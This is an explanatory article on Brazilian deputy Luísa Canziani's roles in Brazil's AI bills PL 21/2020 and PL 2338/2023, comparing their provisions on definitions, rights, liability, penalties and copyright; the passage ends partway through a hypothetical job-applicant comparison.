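# Luísa Canziani and Brazil's AI bills, from PL 21/2020 to PL 2338/2023

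## Who is Luísa Canziani, and what do a rapporteur and a committee chair do?

Luísa Canziani is a Brazilian lawyer and politician from Londrina, in the southern state of Paraná. She has sat since 2019 in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Brazil's Congress, and has held a leading post on both of the country's general bills on artificial intelligence. In 2021 she was rapporteur of PL 21/2020 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, a bill) and wrote the version that the Chamber approved. In 2025 she chaired the Chamber's special committee on PL 2338/2023, which came from the Senate. A rapporteur and a chair have very different powers, so how much of each bill can be called her work depends on which post she held.

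Luísa Canziani won her seat in the 2018 general election, succeeding her father, Alex Canziani, who served five consecutive terms from 1999 to 2019, according to MDWiki's *Luísa Canziani*, a copy of her Wikipedia entry. At 22, she was the youngest of the 594 members of the two houses of Congress, according to *Caçulas estreiam com voz ativa no novo Congresso*, an article on the political news site Congresso em Foco.

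Canziani's committee work already included technology in 2020. That year, according to the Chamber's register of her activity (Câmara dos Deputados, *Luisa Canziani*), she was a full member of the special committees on virtual currencies and on startups and of a working group on 5G networks, and an alternate on the science and technology committee. Most of her other seats dealt with schools and universities. The register lists 87 proposals of her own in 2020 and two for which she was rapporteur. She chaired the science and technology committee in 2023, during her second term. By May 2025 she was secretary-general of the Parliamentary Front for a Competitive Brazil, a caucus of legislators (Congresso em Foco, 2025).

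In that interview she also claimed credit for a law on digital education. She said that her 2021 text on AI had stressed digital literacy and that the idea later became a national policy through a law "that we were able to present". She used the verb *apresentar*, the usual Brazilian word for filing a bill, but "we" could mean she was a lead author, a co-signatory or a supporter. Only her own statement supports her role in the law, so it is safer to credit her with promoting the subject than with the law itself.

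Canziani has belonged to three parties. She entered Congress for the PTB (Brazilian Labour Party) and was still a member when the Chamber approved her AI text in 2021. By May 2025 she was in the PSD (Social Democratic Party), and she ran in the 2026 election for União Brasil. DIAP, which monitors Congress for trade unions, counted 153 deputies who had changed party since the legislature began in 2023 (*104 parlamentares mudam de partido na janela partidária de 2026*, 2026). Of those changes, 104 took place in the "party window", a short period in an election year when deputies can switch without risking their seats, which closed on 3 April 2026. Canziani is not on DIAP's list of those who used it, so she had most likely left the PSD before it opened. Because switching is so common, a deputy's party at a given date is a poor guide to her views on AI.

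On 4 October 2026 she narrowly missed re-election. Brazil elects its deputies by open-list proportional representation, with each state as a single constituency. Parties, or federations of parties that run as one, win seats according to their total vote, and those seats go to the candidates with the most personal votes on each list. União Brasil ran in a federation with the PP (Progressistas), and together they won six of Paraná's 30 seats, according to Band's *Direita radical lidera votação e renova bancada federal do Paraná* (2026). The lowest-placed of the six winners was Marcelo Belinati of the PP, a former mayor of Canziani's home city, Londrina. He received 83,905 votes, about 70,000 of them from Londrina, according to Gonçalves's *Marcelo Belinati é o único candidato de Londrina a ser eleito deputado* (2026).

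With 99.72% of the ballot boxes counted, Felipe (2026), in *Veja os 30 deputados federais eleitos pelo Paraná*, reported that Canziani was just over 3,000 votes short of the cut-off and that the last places could still change. Gonçalves listed her among the Londrina deputies who had failed to win another term. Fifteen of Paraná's sitting deputies were not re-elected. In an interview with Band, the political scientist Luiz Domingos attributed the turnover to a shift from established centrist names to candidates who campaigned on family and religion. His explanation does not link her defeat to her work on AI.

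The new deputies take their seats on 1 February 2027. Until then Canziani keeps hers, with her vote.

### How a bill passes between the two houses

Congress consists of the Chamber, with 513 deputies, and the Senate, with 81 senators. Under the Constitution, an ordinary bill starts in one house and the other reviews it. If the reviewing house approves the bill unchanged, it goes to the president. If the reviewing house rejects it, the bill fails. If the reviewing house amends it, the bill returns to the first house, which has the final say on whether to accept the changes but cannot add new provisions.

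PL 21/2020 began in the Chamber, as a bill by Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy from Ceará. If the Senate had amended it, under this rule it would have gone back to the deputies, who could have restored Canziani's wording. Instead, the senators passed their own bill, PL 2338/2023, by Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, and sent it to the Chamber. The Chamber is now the reviewing house, so any change it makes must go back to the Senate. Even if the deputies rewrite the whole bill, the Senate treats the rewrite as a set of amendments and can accept some and reject others. The deputies can therefore propose an alternative to the Senate's December 2024 text, but they cannot impose it. Their main leverage is delay, because the bill cannot become law without a vote in the Chamber.

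Once both houses have agreed on a text, the president has fifteen working days to sign it or veto it in whole or in part. Congress can override a veto by an absolute majority in each house.

In the Chamber, a bill normally goes first to the standing committees that deal with its subject, such as education, labour or science and technology. Each names a rapporteur and votes on a report. An AI bill concerns many of these committees, and a separate report from each could take years. For such cases the Chamber's rules provide for a special committee, a temporary body that examines one bill in place of all the committees that would otherwise review it. Party leaders name its members, roughly in proportion to their parties' strength. It holds hearings, receives amendments and votes on a single report, which then goes to the full Chamber. A special committee dissolves when it finishes its work or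 when the legislature ends, whichever comes first. A bill from the Senate carries over to the next legislature, so PL 2338/2023 remains pending with or without Canziani and her committee.

If 257 deputies, an absolute majority, vote for urgency, the Chamber can take a bill straight to the floor without waiting for the committees to finish. A rapporteur then gives an opinion in the full sitting in place of the committees, and the deputies debate and vote on it. The procedure saves months, but it also strengthens the rapporteur, because other deputies may see the final wording only shortly before they vote, and no committee has gone through it line by line. The Chamber passed PL 21/2020 under urgency. For PL 2338/2023 it chose a special committee, which allowed time for a long round of hearings and added a committee vote on the rapporteur's draft before the floor vote.

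### What a rapporteur can do and what a chair can do

The rapporteur (*relator*) studies the bill, negotiates with the parties, the government and outside groups, and recommends that colleagues approve or reject it. The rapporteur's main power is over the bill's wording. He or she decides which amendments to recommend and can propose a substitute text (*substitutivo*), a full rewrite that becomes the version the house votes on. The bill keeps its number and author even if almost none of the original text remains, so PL 21/2020 is still Bismarck's bill even though the Chamber passed Canziani's text.

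Other deputies limit what a rapporteur can do. They can demand separate votes on particular passages and remove them, and a committee can reject the whole report, in which case another member writes up the position that won. A rapporteur who wants to succeed writes what a majority will accept, so a substitute text partly reflects bargains. But the rapporteur chooses which bargains to make and puts them into legal language, so it is fair to hold Canziani more responsible than any other deputy for the 2021 wording.

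A committee's chair calls its meetings, sets the agenda and its order, presides over hearings and puts questions to the vote. She votes like any other member. The members approve requests for hearings, but the chair schedules them, which gives her considerable influence over whom the committee hears and when. She can speed up the work or let it slow, and she may refuse an amendment that strays from the subject of the bill. She does not write the report, and the Chamber's rules bar her from presiding while the committee debates or votes on a bill of which she is the author or rapporteur.

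A chair also formally appoints the rapporteur, but for a bill this important the Speaker and the party leaders settle the main posts in advance. Congresso em Foco reported on 7 May 2025, thirteen days before the committee was due to open, that Canziani would be chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a PP deputy from Paraíba, would be rapporteur. Ribeiro had earlier guided Brazil's tax reform through the Chamber as its rapporteur, and Canziani cited this as a reason to trust him with AI.

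Her answers in the interview fit this division of labour. When asked what text to expect, she said she was confident that Ribeiro could listen and build a compromise. When asked whether the Chamber would vote that year, she said it depended on the hearings, the discussions and whether the rapporteur could agree a text with different parts of society. She spoke with more authority about the hearings, which she wanted to organise by sector, with separate ones for agriculture, health, industry, and commerce and services. She also ruled out using the AI bill to regulate social media platforms. A chair can help enforce that limit by keeping the subject off the agenda and rejecting amendments unrelated to the bill, but if the rapporteur had put such a clause in his report, she would have needed votes to remove it.

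The Chamber approved Canziani's 2021 proposal, but the text went no further in the Senate. The interviewer wrongly said that the Chamber had "ignored" it, and she pointed out in her reply that the Chamber had approved it. She is therefore directly responsible for the substance of PL 21/2020 up to the point where the bill left the Chamber. With PL 2338/2023, she can take credit or blame for the committee's pace, its choice of witnesses and the subjects it took up. The senators who passed the bill are responsible for its wording, and Ribeiro is responsible for any rewrite in the Chamber's committee. Canziani could argue for changes, as any deputy can, and as chair she had a better platform than most, but an argument she made in 2025 counts as her work on the text only if it was included in a draft.

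### Timeline of the two bills

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Deputy Eduardo Bismarck files PL 21/2020 in the Chamber. |
| September 2021 | The Chamber approves PL 21/2020 in the substitute text by Canziani (then PTB) and sends it to the Senate. |
| 2023 | Senator Rodrigo Pacheco files PL 2338/2023 in the Senate. |
| December 2024 | The Senate approves PL 2338/2023, which then goes to the Chamber. |
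| 20 May 2025 | Scheduled opening of the Chamber's special committee on PL 2338/2023, with Canziani (then PSD) as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro (PP) as rapporteur. |
| 4 October 2026 | Canziani (now União Brasil) misses re-election. |
| 1 February 2027 | The newly elected Chamber takes office, without her. |

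## What did her 2021 text for PL 21/2020 provide, and how was it received?

Eduardo Bismarck filed PL 21/2020, a bill of 16 articles, on 4 February 2020. According to *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial*, a 2021 technical note by Salomão, Leme and colleagues from the Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV), the bill set out definitions, aims and principles, then devoted two articles to the rights of people with an interest in an AI system, one to the duties of public and private actors, and six to the work of government. In his written justification, Bismarck described the principles, rights and duties as compulsory.

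The Chamber's science and technology committee, where Canziani was rapporteur, held public hearings on the bill. Bruno Bioni, founder of Data Privacy Brasil, a research and training organisation, spoke at one of them. The Chamber then took the bill to the floor under an urgency procedure. On 28 September 2021, one day before the vote, Canziani presented the version that industry associations endorsed.

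Why the post went to her is less clear. Silva, Pita and Costa (2022), in *Perspectivas e tendências regulatórias da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, attribute it to her becoming president of the Digital Front, a cross-party caucus on the digital economy. But they date that change to October 2021, after the Chamber had passed her text, so it cannot be the reason. They give better evidence that the caucus had an interest in the bill. The caucus defended her text as a law meant to guide AI, not restrict it, and took advice from an institute that technology executives and trade associations fund and lead. The head of Google in Brazil opened the ceremony at which Canziani took over the caucus.

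Advisers to the caucus also told these scholars that the Chamber had hurried because they wanted it to act before the Senate. A more restrictive bill by Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, PL 872/2021, had reached the Senate's voting agenda without passing through committees. That would explain the timing, though it does not show that companies wrote the text.

Canziani's substitute was shorter than Bismarck's bill and changed its character:

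| | Bismarck's original | Approved text |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 16 articles | 10 articles |
| Stated subject | Principles, rights, duties and governance instruments for the use of AI | Foundations, principles and guidelines for developing and applying AI |
| Rights of people affected | Two separate articles | A right to certain information, within the transparency principle |
| Duties of developers and operators | A separate article | No separate article; sector bodies to set duties later |
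| Labour rights and reducing inequality | Both named | Neither named |

She also removed impact reports, a tool for supervision, from the approved version. Early versions let public authorities request these reports, which describe an AI system's life cycle and the safeguards at each stage, according to *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian “Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2021), a bulletin from the law firm TozziniFreire.

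### Definition, aims and principles

The Câmara dos Deputados's final text, dated 30 September 2021, defines an AI system as one that pursues goals set by humans, learns from data how to perceive, interpret and interact with its surroundings, and makes predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. Article 2 gives an open list of techniques: machine learning, systems based on knowledge or logic, and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The list closely follows an annex to the AI regulation that the European Commission proposed in April 2021.

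The text excludes automation that only follows preset parameters and cannot learn. This is hard to reconcile with the list, because many logic-based systems do not learn. If a public agency used a fixed-rule program to refuse benefits, the law would not apply. Canziani's definition also omits "content", which the Commission included among the things an AI system produces. In a 2025 interview, Congresso em Foco's *Câmara quer nova abordagem para projeto de IA do Senado*, she recalled that generative AI was not yet under discussion.

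Most of the aims in article 3 are economic: growth, productivity, competitiveness, a place in global value chains and research for industry. The article also lists better public services, social well-being and environmental protection. Article 4 adds fifteen "foundations", including free enterprise, the freedom of business models, human rights, non-discrimination and data protection. It does not rank them, so a judge would have to decide what happens when two conflict.

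Article 5 contains the eight principles. It defines "non-discrimination" as mitigating the possibility that someone uses a system for discriminatory, unlawful or abusive ends. Under "search for neutrality", it recommends that developers and operators try to identify and reduce biases that break existing law. If a bank's credit model unintentionally gives Black applicants lower scores, the case fits better under neutrality, where the text only recommends action, because nobody is using the model in order to discriminate.

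The transparency principle is firmer, because it gives people a right to clear and accurate information. It covers three things:

- that they are communicating directly with an AI system, such as a customer-service chatbot;
- who operates the system;
- the general criteria by which it works, if it could pose a significant risk to fundamental rights.

Trade and industrial secrets limit this right, and other laws can make exceptions to it. A rejected borrower could learn what kinds of factors a model uses, but the text gives no right to the reasons for that rejection.

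Safety measures must be reasonable, available at the time and economically viable. Under "responsible innovation", developers and operators document their internal management and are responsible for the system's results to the extent of their own part in it.

The last principle allows developers to train AI on copyrighted works, provided this does not affect the owner's normal exploitation of them. Another law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *Projeto de Lei sobre o desenvolvimento e aplicação de Inteligência Artificial*, noted that Brazil's copyright law had no such exception. Although listed as a principle, this clause would have given developers an immediate legal benefit.

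### When the state may intervene

Under Article 6, public authorities should make specific rules for uses of AI only when "absolutely necessary" to secure compliance with existing law. Each sector's regulator acts within its field, so the central bank would deal with AI in banking and the health regulators with AI in medicine.

Intervention must be proportionate to a system's concrete risks and their likelihood. Regulators must weigh those risks against the system's social and economic benefits and against the risks of similar systems without AI. For example, they would compare a hospital's diagnostic program with the existing method of diagnosis and its errors. The comparison is sensible, but the text does not list high-risk uses or ban any use. Where an authority finds high risk, it may request information about safety measures, again subject to trade secrets. Where risk is low, it should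 use flexible methods that encourage innovation.

Her text required authorities to hold a public consultation and carry out a regulatory impact analysis, which estimates a proposed rule's effects, before adopting any rule that affects AI. This analysis was the only compulsory impact study, because the text no longer included the impact reports from earlier versions, which would have examined the AI system itself.

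Article 7 promotes research, workforce training, teacher education and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under relaxed rules. Article 8 leaves sector bodies to apply the guidelines, under regulations from the federal executive. These bodies must monitor risk management, establish "rights, duties and responsibilities" and recognise self-regulatory institutions. Much of what Bismarck had put into the law itself would thus have come later, from several agencies and at no fixed date.

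Article 9 of Canziani's text reserves AI legislation to the federal level. A 2021 law in the state of Ceará requires human supervision of all AI systems, according to Silva and colleagues at the University of Brasília. Canziani's text would have put such state laws in doubt without creating an equivalent federal duty.

### Liability and self-regulation

Under the text, future liability rules should be based on fault, so the injured person would have to show negligence or intent unless another law provides otherwise. The rules should also consider each company's actual part in the harm and whether it can demonstrate "reasonable efforts" in line with international standards and best market practice. This is a guideline for later legislation, so it would not by itself have settled a claim in court.

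The text makes two exceptions. In consumer relations, a company is liable without fault, but only to the extent that it actually took part in the harmful event. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, are liable for damage their agents cause and can recover the money from an agent who was at fault.

Brazilian consumer law ordinarily lets a consumer claim the full loss from any of the suppliers who caused it. The consumer exception refers to the Consumer Protection Code but limits each company's liability to its own share of the harm, so a consumer might have had to work out how much came from the developer, the data supplier and the shop. People who are not consumers would face the fault rule unless another law helped them. For example, a job applicant wrongly rejected by a recruitment program is not a consumer, because the applicant buys nothing from the employer.

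The text links self-regulation to liability. It encourages companies to adopt codes of conduct that follow the article 5 principles, and these codes can serve as an indication of compliance. "Best market practices" also count in judging a company's efforts, so an industry could influence the standard of care its own members must meet.

The approved text creates no AI regulator and contains no fines or other penalties of its own. Its firmest provisions for the private sector are the right to information, the consumer liability rule and the permission to train on copyrighted works. Its other provisions for companies are mostly softer duties to mitigate, seek and consider. The text is light-touch because its strictest procedural language applies to the state, which would have had to consult, analyse and show necessity before regulating.

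### The vote of 29 September 2021

According to the official summary of the sitting, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (2021), the deputies first dealt with a request to take the bill off the day's agenda. Canziani then gave her opinion. Leo de Brito, of the left-wing Workers' Party (PT), asked for a one-session postponement because he wanted changes to the text. He later withdrew his party's obstruction motions, and the PT supported the bill.

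Defending the text, Canziani told the deputies that she had drawn on the best international experience. She took risk-based management from the European Union and concepts of AI from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Congresso em Foco reported. She said that failing to pass the bill that day would inhibit investment. The Rio Times quoted her as seeking "a principled [principles-based] law that promotes the use of technology", with people at the centre of the debate.

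Her claim about Europe is only partly right. The Commission's proposal banned some practices, set requirements for high-risk systems and provided for fines. Canziani adopted the idea that regulation should increase with risk, but left out the obligations and penalties that the European proposal attached to it.

The Chamber approved her substitute by 413 votes to 15, according to TozziniFreire. The left-wing PSOL was the only party to oppose it. Speaking for the party, Talíria Petrone acknowledged that the text had improved but asked for more hearings and a longer debate, like the one before Brazil's 2014 internet law. She feared the law would have gaps that would appear only when it was enforced.

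The deputies then rejected two PT amendments. One would have required a prior impact study, with a public report, for high-risk AI, which would have restored some of the scrutiny lost when the impact reports were dropped. The other concerned discrimination. Congresso em Foco described it as a way for users to take part in preventing discrimination, and TozziniFreire as diversity measures in public administration. The bill then went to the Senate, which declared it moot on 10 December 2024, according to the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020*.

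### Objections and replies

Some of the best-known criticisms are of Bismarck's original bill and apply to Canziani's text only where she kept his approach. The main defence of her version is the *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial* from ABES, the software companies' association, which signed it with 14 other organisations. These included associations of technology companies, credit bureaus and retailers, whose members had a direct interest in how Brazil regulated AI.

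Salomão and colleagues at FGV, writing about the original bill, considered urgency incompatible with the public debate the subject needed. They asked for new consultations and a dedicated working group, and noted that the European Commission had received 1,215 contributions before making its proposal. ABES and its co-signatories replied that the debate had matured through hearings and work on the national AI strategy, which the government published in April 2021.

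There had been some exchange with critics, and after the vote Bismarck publicly thanked Caroline Tauk, a federal judge who co-wrote the FGV note. But the reply does not justify voting one day after the associations' preferred version appeared. The associations accepted that a detailed debate was still to come, once companies, academics and public bodies had observed concrete uses in each sector. They were content to have that debate after the law passed, while FGV wanted more of it beforehand.

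**Weak duties.** Data Privacy Brasil, also commenting on the original bill, found it too reliant on principles and too focused on economic aims. It thought principles could guide conduct until institutions were ready for more specific duties, but wanted them combined with enforceable rules. It also proposed a precautionary principle, under which uses of AI that posed greater threats to fundamental rights would require stronger safeguards or, in serious cases, be ruled out.

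The approved text met a few of its requests. It added "prevention" alongside safety in the principles, and protection against abusive market practices in the foundations. It did not include a precautionary principle, and it dropped the separate article on duties.

ABES and its allies argued that a first law should be general so that later laws and regulations could respond to new developments. They favoured good practice over prior bans and pointed out that AI is used in oil exploration and farming, often without personal data. This is a fair reason not to impose one detailed code on every use, but it does not explain why the law could not set minimum duties for systems used to decide on people's credit, jobs or benefits.

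Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues made a similar objection in *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial*, a 2022 paper for IRIS, a Brazilian institute that studies the internet and society. They argued that the approved text's clauses on discrimination and neutrality had little legal force and no consequences for a breach. They wanted an explicit anti-racist principle, and cited a news report that a facial recognition system in Ceará had included the American actor Michael B. Jordan as a suspect in a massacre. The associations' general answer was that existing law already protects individual rights. Bans on discrimination would still apply, but they do not require a developer to test a system before someone suffers harm.

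Silva and colleagues at IRIS also called the three transparency cases a step backwards from the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law. Article 20 of that law lets people request a review of fully automated decisions and ask for information about the criteria behind them. The objection goes too far, because Canziani's text called for harmony with the LGPD and did not repeal it.

Their point about review is stronger. The LGPD's right to review covers only fully automated decisions, and research by Transparência Brasil with IRIS and other groups found that one usually cannot say that software alone makes government decisions. If an official signs off on a program's recommendation, the citizen may have no right to a review. Canziani's text did not close this gap in existing law, so pointing to existing law does not answer the criticism.

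The FGV paper treated the original bill as binding law with real duties, and criticized it for setting no penalties for breaking them. It contrasted the bill with the European proposal, which allowed fines of up to €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Canziani's substitute reduced the mismatch between duties and penalties by removing most of the duties, though the criticism was presumably a call to add penalties.

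ABES and the other signatories answered that Brazil's institutions were strong enough without a new authority or specific sanctions, and that public money was short. Their argument about institutions holds where an AI system breaks a law that already carries penalties, such as the LGPD or consumer law, but not for requirements found only in the new text, such as documenting internal management. Sector regulators might have enforced some of these requirements, but their powers vary, and recruitment software has no obvious sector regulator.

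Several jurists criticized the fault-based liability rule. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto considered PL 21/2020's treatment of liability mistaken and proposed a regime that would vary with the type of AI. Fernandes (2022), in *Nem subjetiva, nem objetiva* ("neither fault-based nor strict"), regarded the choice between the two as a false dichotomy. He wrote after Senate hearings at which the jurists Caitlin Mulholland, Anderson Schreiber and Nelson Rosenvald had spoken.

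The fullest criticism of the approved wording came from IRIS, which called the liability provisions inconsistent and harmful. The text referred to several legal regimes without making clear when each applied, and a company could reduce its liability by citing market practice. IRIS argued that if companies do not pay for their systems' errors, the people harmed will bear the loss, and in Brazil they are often already vulnerable. It preferred that companies compensate victims promptly under strict liability and then divide the cost among themselves according to fault. Individual programmers, researchers and users would be liable only if they were at fault, though the burden of proof could be reversed.

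The associations defended liability in proportion to each company's role and stressed that the text kept the existing rules for consumers and the state. Proportional liability matters in a long supply chain, where a small firm may have adapted a model it did not build and cannot inspect. Those exceptions also answer part of the objection for many consumers and users of public services, but they do little for a rejected job applicant, who would have to prove negligence in a system whose workings the employer or developer could keep secret.

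## Why did the Senate replace her text, and how does PL 2338/2023 differ?

In 2022 the Senate asked a commission of jurists for a new draft, and they concluded that Brazil needed enforceable rights and duties as well as principles. In December 2024 the senators passed a bill developed from that draft. Canziani's text lapsed the same day, without the Senate ever rejecting it on its merits.

### From her text to Pacheco's bill

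On 27 October 2021, less than a month after the Chamber's vote, a group of jurists sent the senators an open letter opposing fault-based liability, which they thought endangered victims' right to compensation. The Senate formally received PL 21/2020 on 3 February 2022 and joined it to other AI bills so that senators would examine them together.

Two weeks later Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, set up a commission of 18 jurists to write a substitute for three of the bills, including hers. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor who specialises in data protection, was rapporteur. The members included Bruno Bioni, who had spoken at the Chamber's hearings on PL 21/2020. The commission held public hearings and an international seminar, and delivered a draft in December 2022. Pacheco reused most of it in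 PL 2338/2023, which he filed in May 2023.

That August the Senate created a temporary committee on AI, with Eduardo Gomes, of the right-wing Liberal Party, as rapporteur. By June 2024 the committee had ten bills before it, according to the Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024), a committee agenda. Gomes was already recommending that it pass a rewritten version of Pacheco's bill and declare the others moot. One attempt to vote failed, which Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news outlet, blamed on lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), and on resistance from the right. The committee approved the bill on 5 December 2024, after five deadline extensions and with 85 amendments incorporated, according to the law firm Covington's *Key votes expected on Brazil's artificial intelligence legal framework* (2024).

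The full Senate also approved the bill on 10 December, in a symbolic vote, which produces no count. Four senators registered their opposition: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta, according to the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. The same decision made PL 21/2020 *prejudicada*, the Brazilian procedural term for a bill made moot by another decision, and Senado Federal records show that it was archived with six other bills. The Senate sent its own bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

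### Why the jurists wanted more than principles

The Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the commission's report, starts from people whom AI already affects, such as those whose credit applications or eligibility for a public programme a system assesses. The jurists wanted to give these people rights, and to give companies predictable rules and a supervisor. They argued that a country can both protect rights and encourage innovation, because a firm that knows its obligations can invest with more confidence.

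The jurists proposed some rights for anyone dealing with an AI system, and stronger ones, such as the right to contest a decision, for people on whom the system had legal or other significant effects. Companies' duties would also increase with risk. The jurists wanted a public database of impact assessments so that outsiders could learn about risks and challenge them.

The jurists also gave a reason specific to Brazil. The country has deep structural inequalities, racism above all, and an automated system can reproduce them without anyone intending it. The draft therefore defined indirect discrimination, using a regional convention against racism that Brazil had adopted with constitutional force. The jurists warned against transplanting foreign law, though Covington described the later bill as modelled on the EU's AI Act. The bill's risk tiers do resemble the EU's, but the commission took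 its language on racism from the regional convention.

The Senado Federal's *Nota Informativa* (2022) shows that the 102 written submissions to the commission split largely by sector. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights groups, feared that PL 21/2020 would remain a set of principles with no effective way to carry them out. A research group at Mackenzie University pointed out that the bill did not say which bodies could police it. Most business groups praised the principles-based approach. They included Febraban, the banks' federation, and ABES, the software association that had defended Canziani's text in 2021.

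### The case for a lighter law

Some supporters of a lighter law still wanted regulation. IAB, a national lawyers' institute, argued that detailed rules on technology soon become obsolete. It called Gomes's July 2024 version extremely complex and wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI through general principles, backed by quick enforcement and guarantees for users. ITS Rio (2024), a technology policy institute, proposed a different, three-part structure covering competition, risk control and support for innovation. It complained that the draft did nothing to create jobs or protect new firms from dominant ones.

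In 2022 ABES and the internet association Abranet had also objected to duplication, asking Congress not to regulate what existing law already covered, so that companies would not face two sets of duties for the same conduct. Shortly before the committee's vote, Brasil de Fato listed the CNI, Google and Meta among those resisting the bill. But industry also had reasons to want a law. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, wrote that the lack of a specific framework creates legal uncertainty.

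To address the worry that the law would become obsolete, the Senate put the main duties in the bill and left much of the detail to regulators. Companies would still have to wait for the regulators' rules to learn exactly what to do, as they would have under Canziani's text.

### What the Senate approved

The Senado Federal (2024) text defines an AI system as one that infers, from the data or information it receives, how to produce results such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The inclusion of "content" covers generative AI, which the 2021 definition did not mention. The new definition also drops the express exclusion of automation that cannot learn. In 2022, critics at the Catholic university PUCRS and the AI ethics society AIRES objected that this exclusion would leave out even Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. ABES replied that without the exclusion, the law might cover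 spreadsheet formulas. Simple fixed-rule programs may still fall outside the Senate's definition, depending on what counts as inferring.

Article 13 of PL 2338/2023 prohibits systems meant to induce people to behave in ways that harm their health, safety or fundamental rights, or to exploit their vulnerabilities to that end. It also bans assessing people's traits or past behaviour to predict whether they will commit crimes. Other bans cover child sexual abuse material, certain social scoring by the state and autonomous weapons. Police may use real-time facial recognition in public places only in listed cases. Article 1 exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence, so the weapons ban does not apply to them.

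PL 2338/2023's list of high-risk systems includes those used in recruitment, access to education and essential services, medical diagnosis, border control and the courts. Before putting a system into use, a company may carry out a voluntary preliminary assessment of its risk. Doing so counts as good practice and can help the company if a regulator later considers a penalty. The regulator can reclassify a system after hearing the company's defence.

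A company whose system is classified as high-risk must test it, keep records, reduce discriminatory bias and provide human supervision. It must also carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, which examines effects on fundamental rights and sets out measures to prevent or reverse harm. The assessment's conclusions are public, except for trade secrets.

Under PL 2338/2023, anyone affected by an AI system has a right to know that they are interacting with it, to privacy and to the correction of unlawful bias. People affected by high-risk systems can also demand a free explanation in simple language, contest the result and ask for human review. Trade secrets limit what a company must explain, and other safeguards replace human supervision where it would be impossible or require disproportionate effort.

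Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, must document them and assess their likely risks. If a model poses systemic risk, meaning it could significantly harm individual and social rights, the developer must also test for foreseeable harms, reduce them and publish a summary of the training data before release.

Under PL 2338/2023, the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, would coordinate a national system in which sector regulators keep authority over their own fields, and would regulate directly where no sector regulator exists. CGI.br, the committee that steers Brazil's internet governance, supported this decentralised arrangement in 2026. Fines could reach R$50 million or 2% of annual revenue, according to *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?*, a guide by the compliance company FairNow. Regulators could also suspend an AI system.

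Under PL 2338/2023, the Consumer Protection Code continues to govern liability in consumer cases, and the Civil Code and other laws govern the rest. A court decides between fault-based and strict liability by looking at the system's autonomy and risk and at who is involved. The court must reverse the burden of proof when the victim is at a disadvantage or the system's workings make proof too onerous.

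PL 2338/2023 requires developers to disclose which copyrighted works they used. Research bodies, libraries, museums, journalists and educational institutions may mine works for non-commercial purposes under certain conditions. Commercial developers must pay, and owners can refuse the use of their works. Artists had pressed for such protection, and a group led by the producer Paula Lavigne met Pacheco, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs*.

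### What the senators softened

The jurists' draft would have required a preliminary assessment of every AI system. According to a Senado Federal report, Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed an amendment to delete those provisions. The committee rejected it, but the approved text makes the assessment optional. The draft also based the stronger individual rights on a system's effect on a person, whereas the approved text grants them only when the system is classified as high-risk. A company that successfully disputes that classification therefore avoids both the duties attached to it and the stronger rights.

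The liability rules changed more. The jurists had proposed strict liability for high-risk systems and presumed fault for the rest, under which the company would have had to prove that it had acted properly. The senators returned to existing law instead, which gave business groups part of what they had asked for, though the rule on the burden of proof still helps victims.

Online platforms also benefited. Brownpipe's *Senado aprova marco regulatório para inteligência artificial no Brasil* notes that the senators left social media algorithms off the high-risk list. According to Brasil de Fato, Gomes also removed two provisions on "information integrity", roughly the reliability and diversity of public information, at the opposition's request. One had made risks to information integrity a factor in deciding whether a system was high-risk. A critic quoted by the outlet thought the cut might have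 little effect, because information integrity remains among the law's foundations. That status can guide how a judge reads other articles, but it does not put a system on the high-risk list.

The statement of purpose also changed. *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) began with fundamental rights and safe, reliable systems. The approved version adds responsible innovation and competitiveness, both prominent aims of Canziani's text.

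### The two texts side by side

| | Canziani's text, 2021 | Senate text, 2024 | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Learns from data and pursues human-set goals; excludes automation that cannot learn | Infers how to produce results, including content | Predictions, recommendations and decisions as typical results |
| Duties | Mostly general principles; sector bodies add detail later | Bans; tests, records and impact assessments for high-risk systems | Stricter treatment of greater risk; voluntary codes of conduct |
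| Rights | Information in three situations | Information and bias correction for all; explanation, challenge and human review for high-risk systems | Right to know one is dealing with AI; protection of trade secrets |
| Regulator | Existing sector bodies | Sector bodies, with the ANPD as coordinator | Sector bodies' role |
| Penalties | None of its own | Fines, suspension and other sanctions | Nothing |
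| Liability | Fault as the guideline for future rules, with exceptions for consumers and public services | Existing law; burden of proof can shift to the company | Separate treatment of consumer cases |
| Copyright | Training allowed if it does not harm normal exploitation of the work | Disclosure and payment; exceptions for research and similar uses | Some use without permission, now much narrower |

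Overlap in the last column does not always mean that the jurists borrowed from her text. They had it to consult, but several of these ideas also appear in the LGPD or in European law.

### A job applicant under each text

Suppose a company buys software that ranks job applications and gives low scores to people with gaps in their employment. The software rejects a qualified woman who took two years off to care for a child, although nobody at the company intended to exclude mothers.

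Under Canziani's text, a rejected job applicant could have learned who operated the AI system and perhaps its general criteria, but not why she was rejected. The LGPD's right to a review would have helped her only if no human had taken part in the decision. The company would have had no duty to test the system for bias beforehand, and no authority could have fined it under the text, although data protection and employment law would still have applied. In court, she would probably have had to prove negligence.

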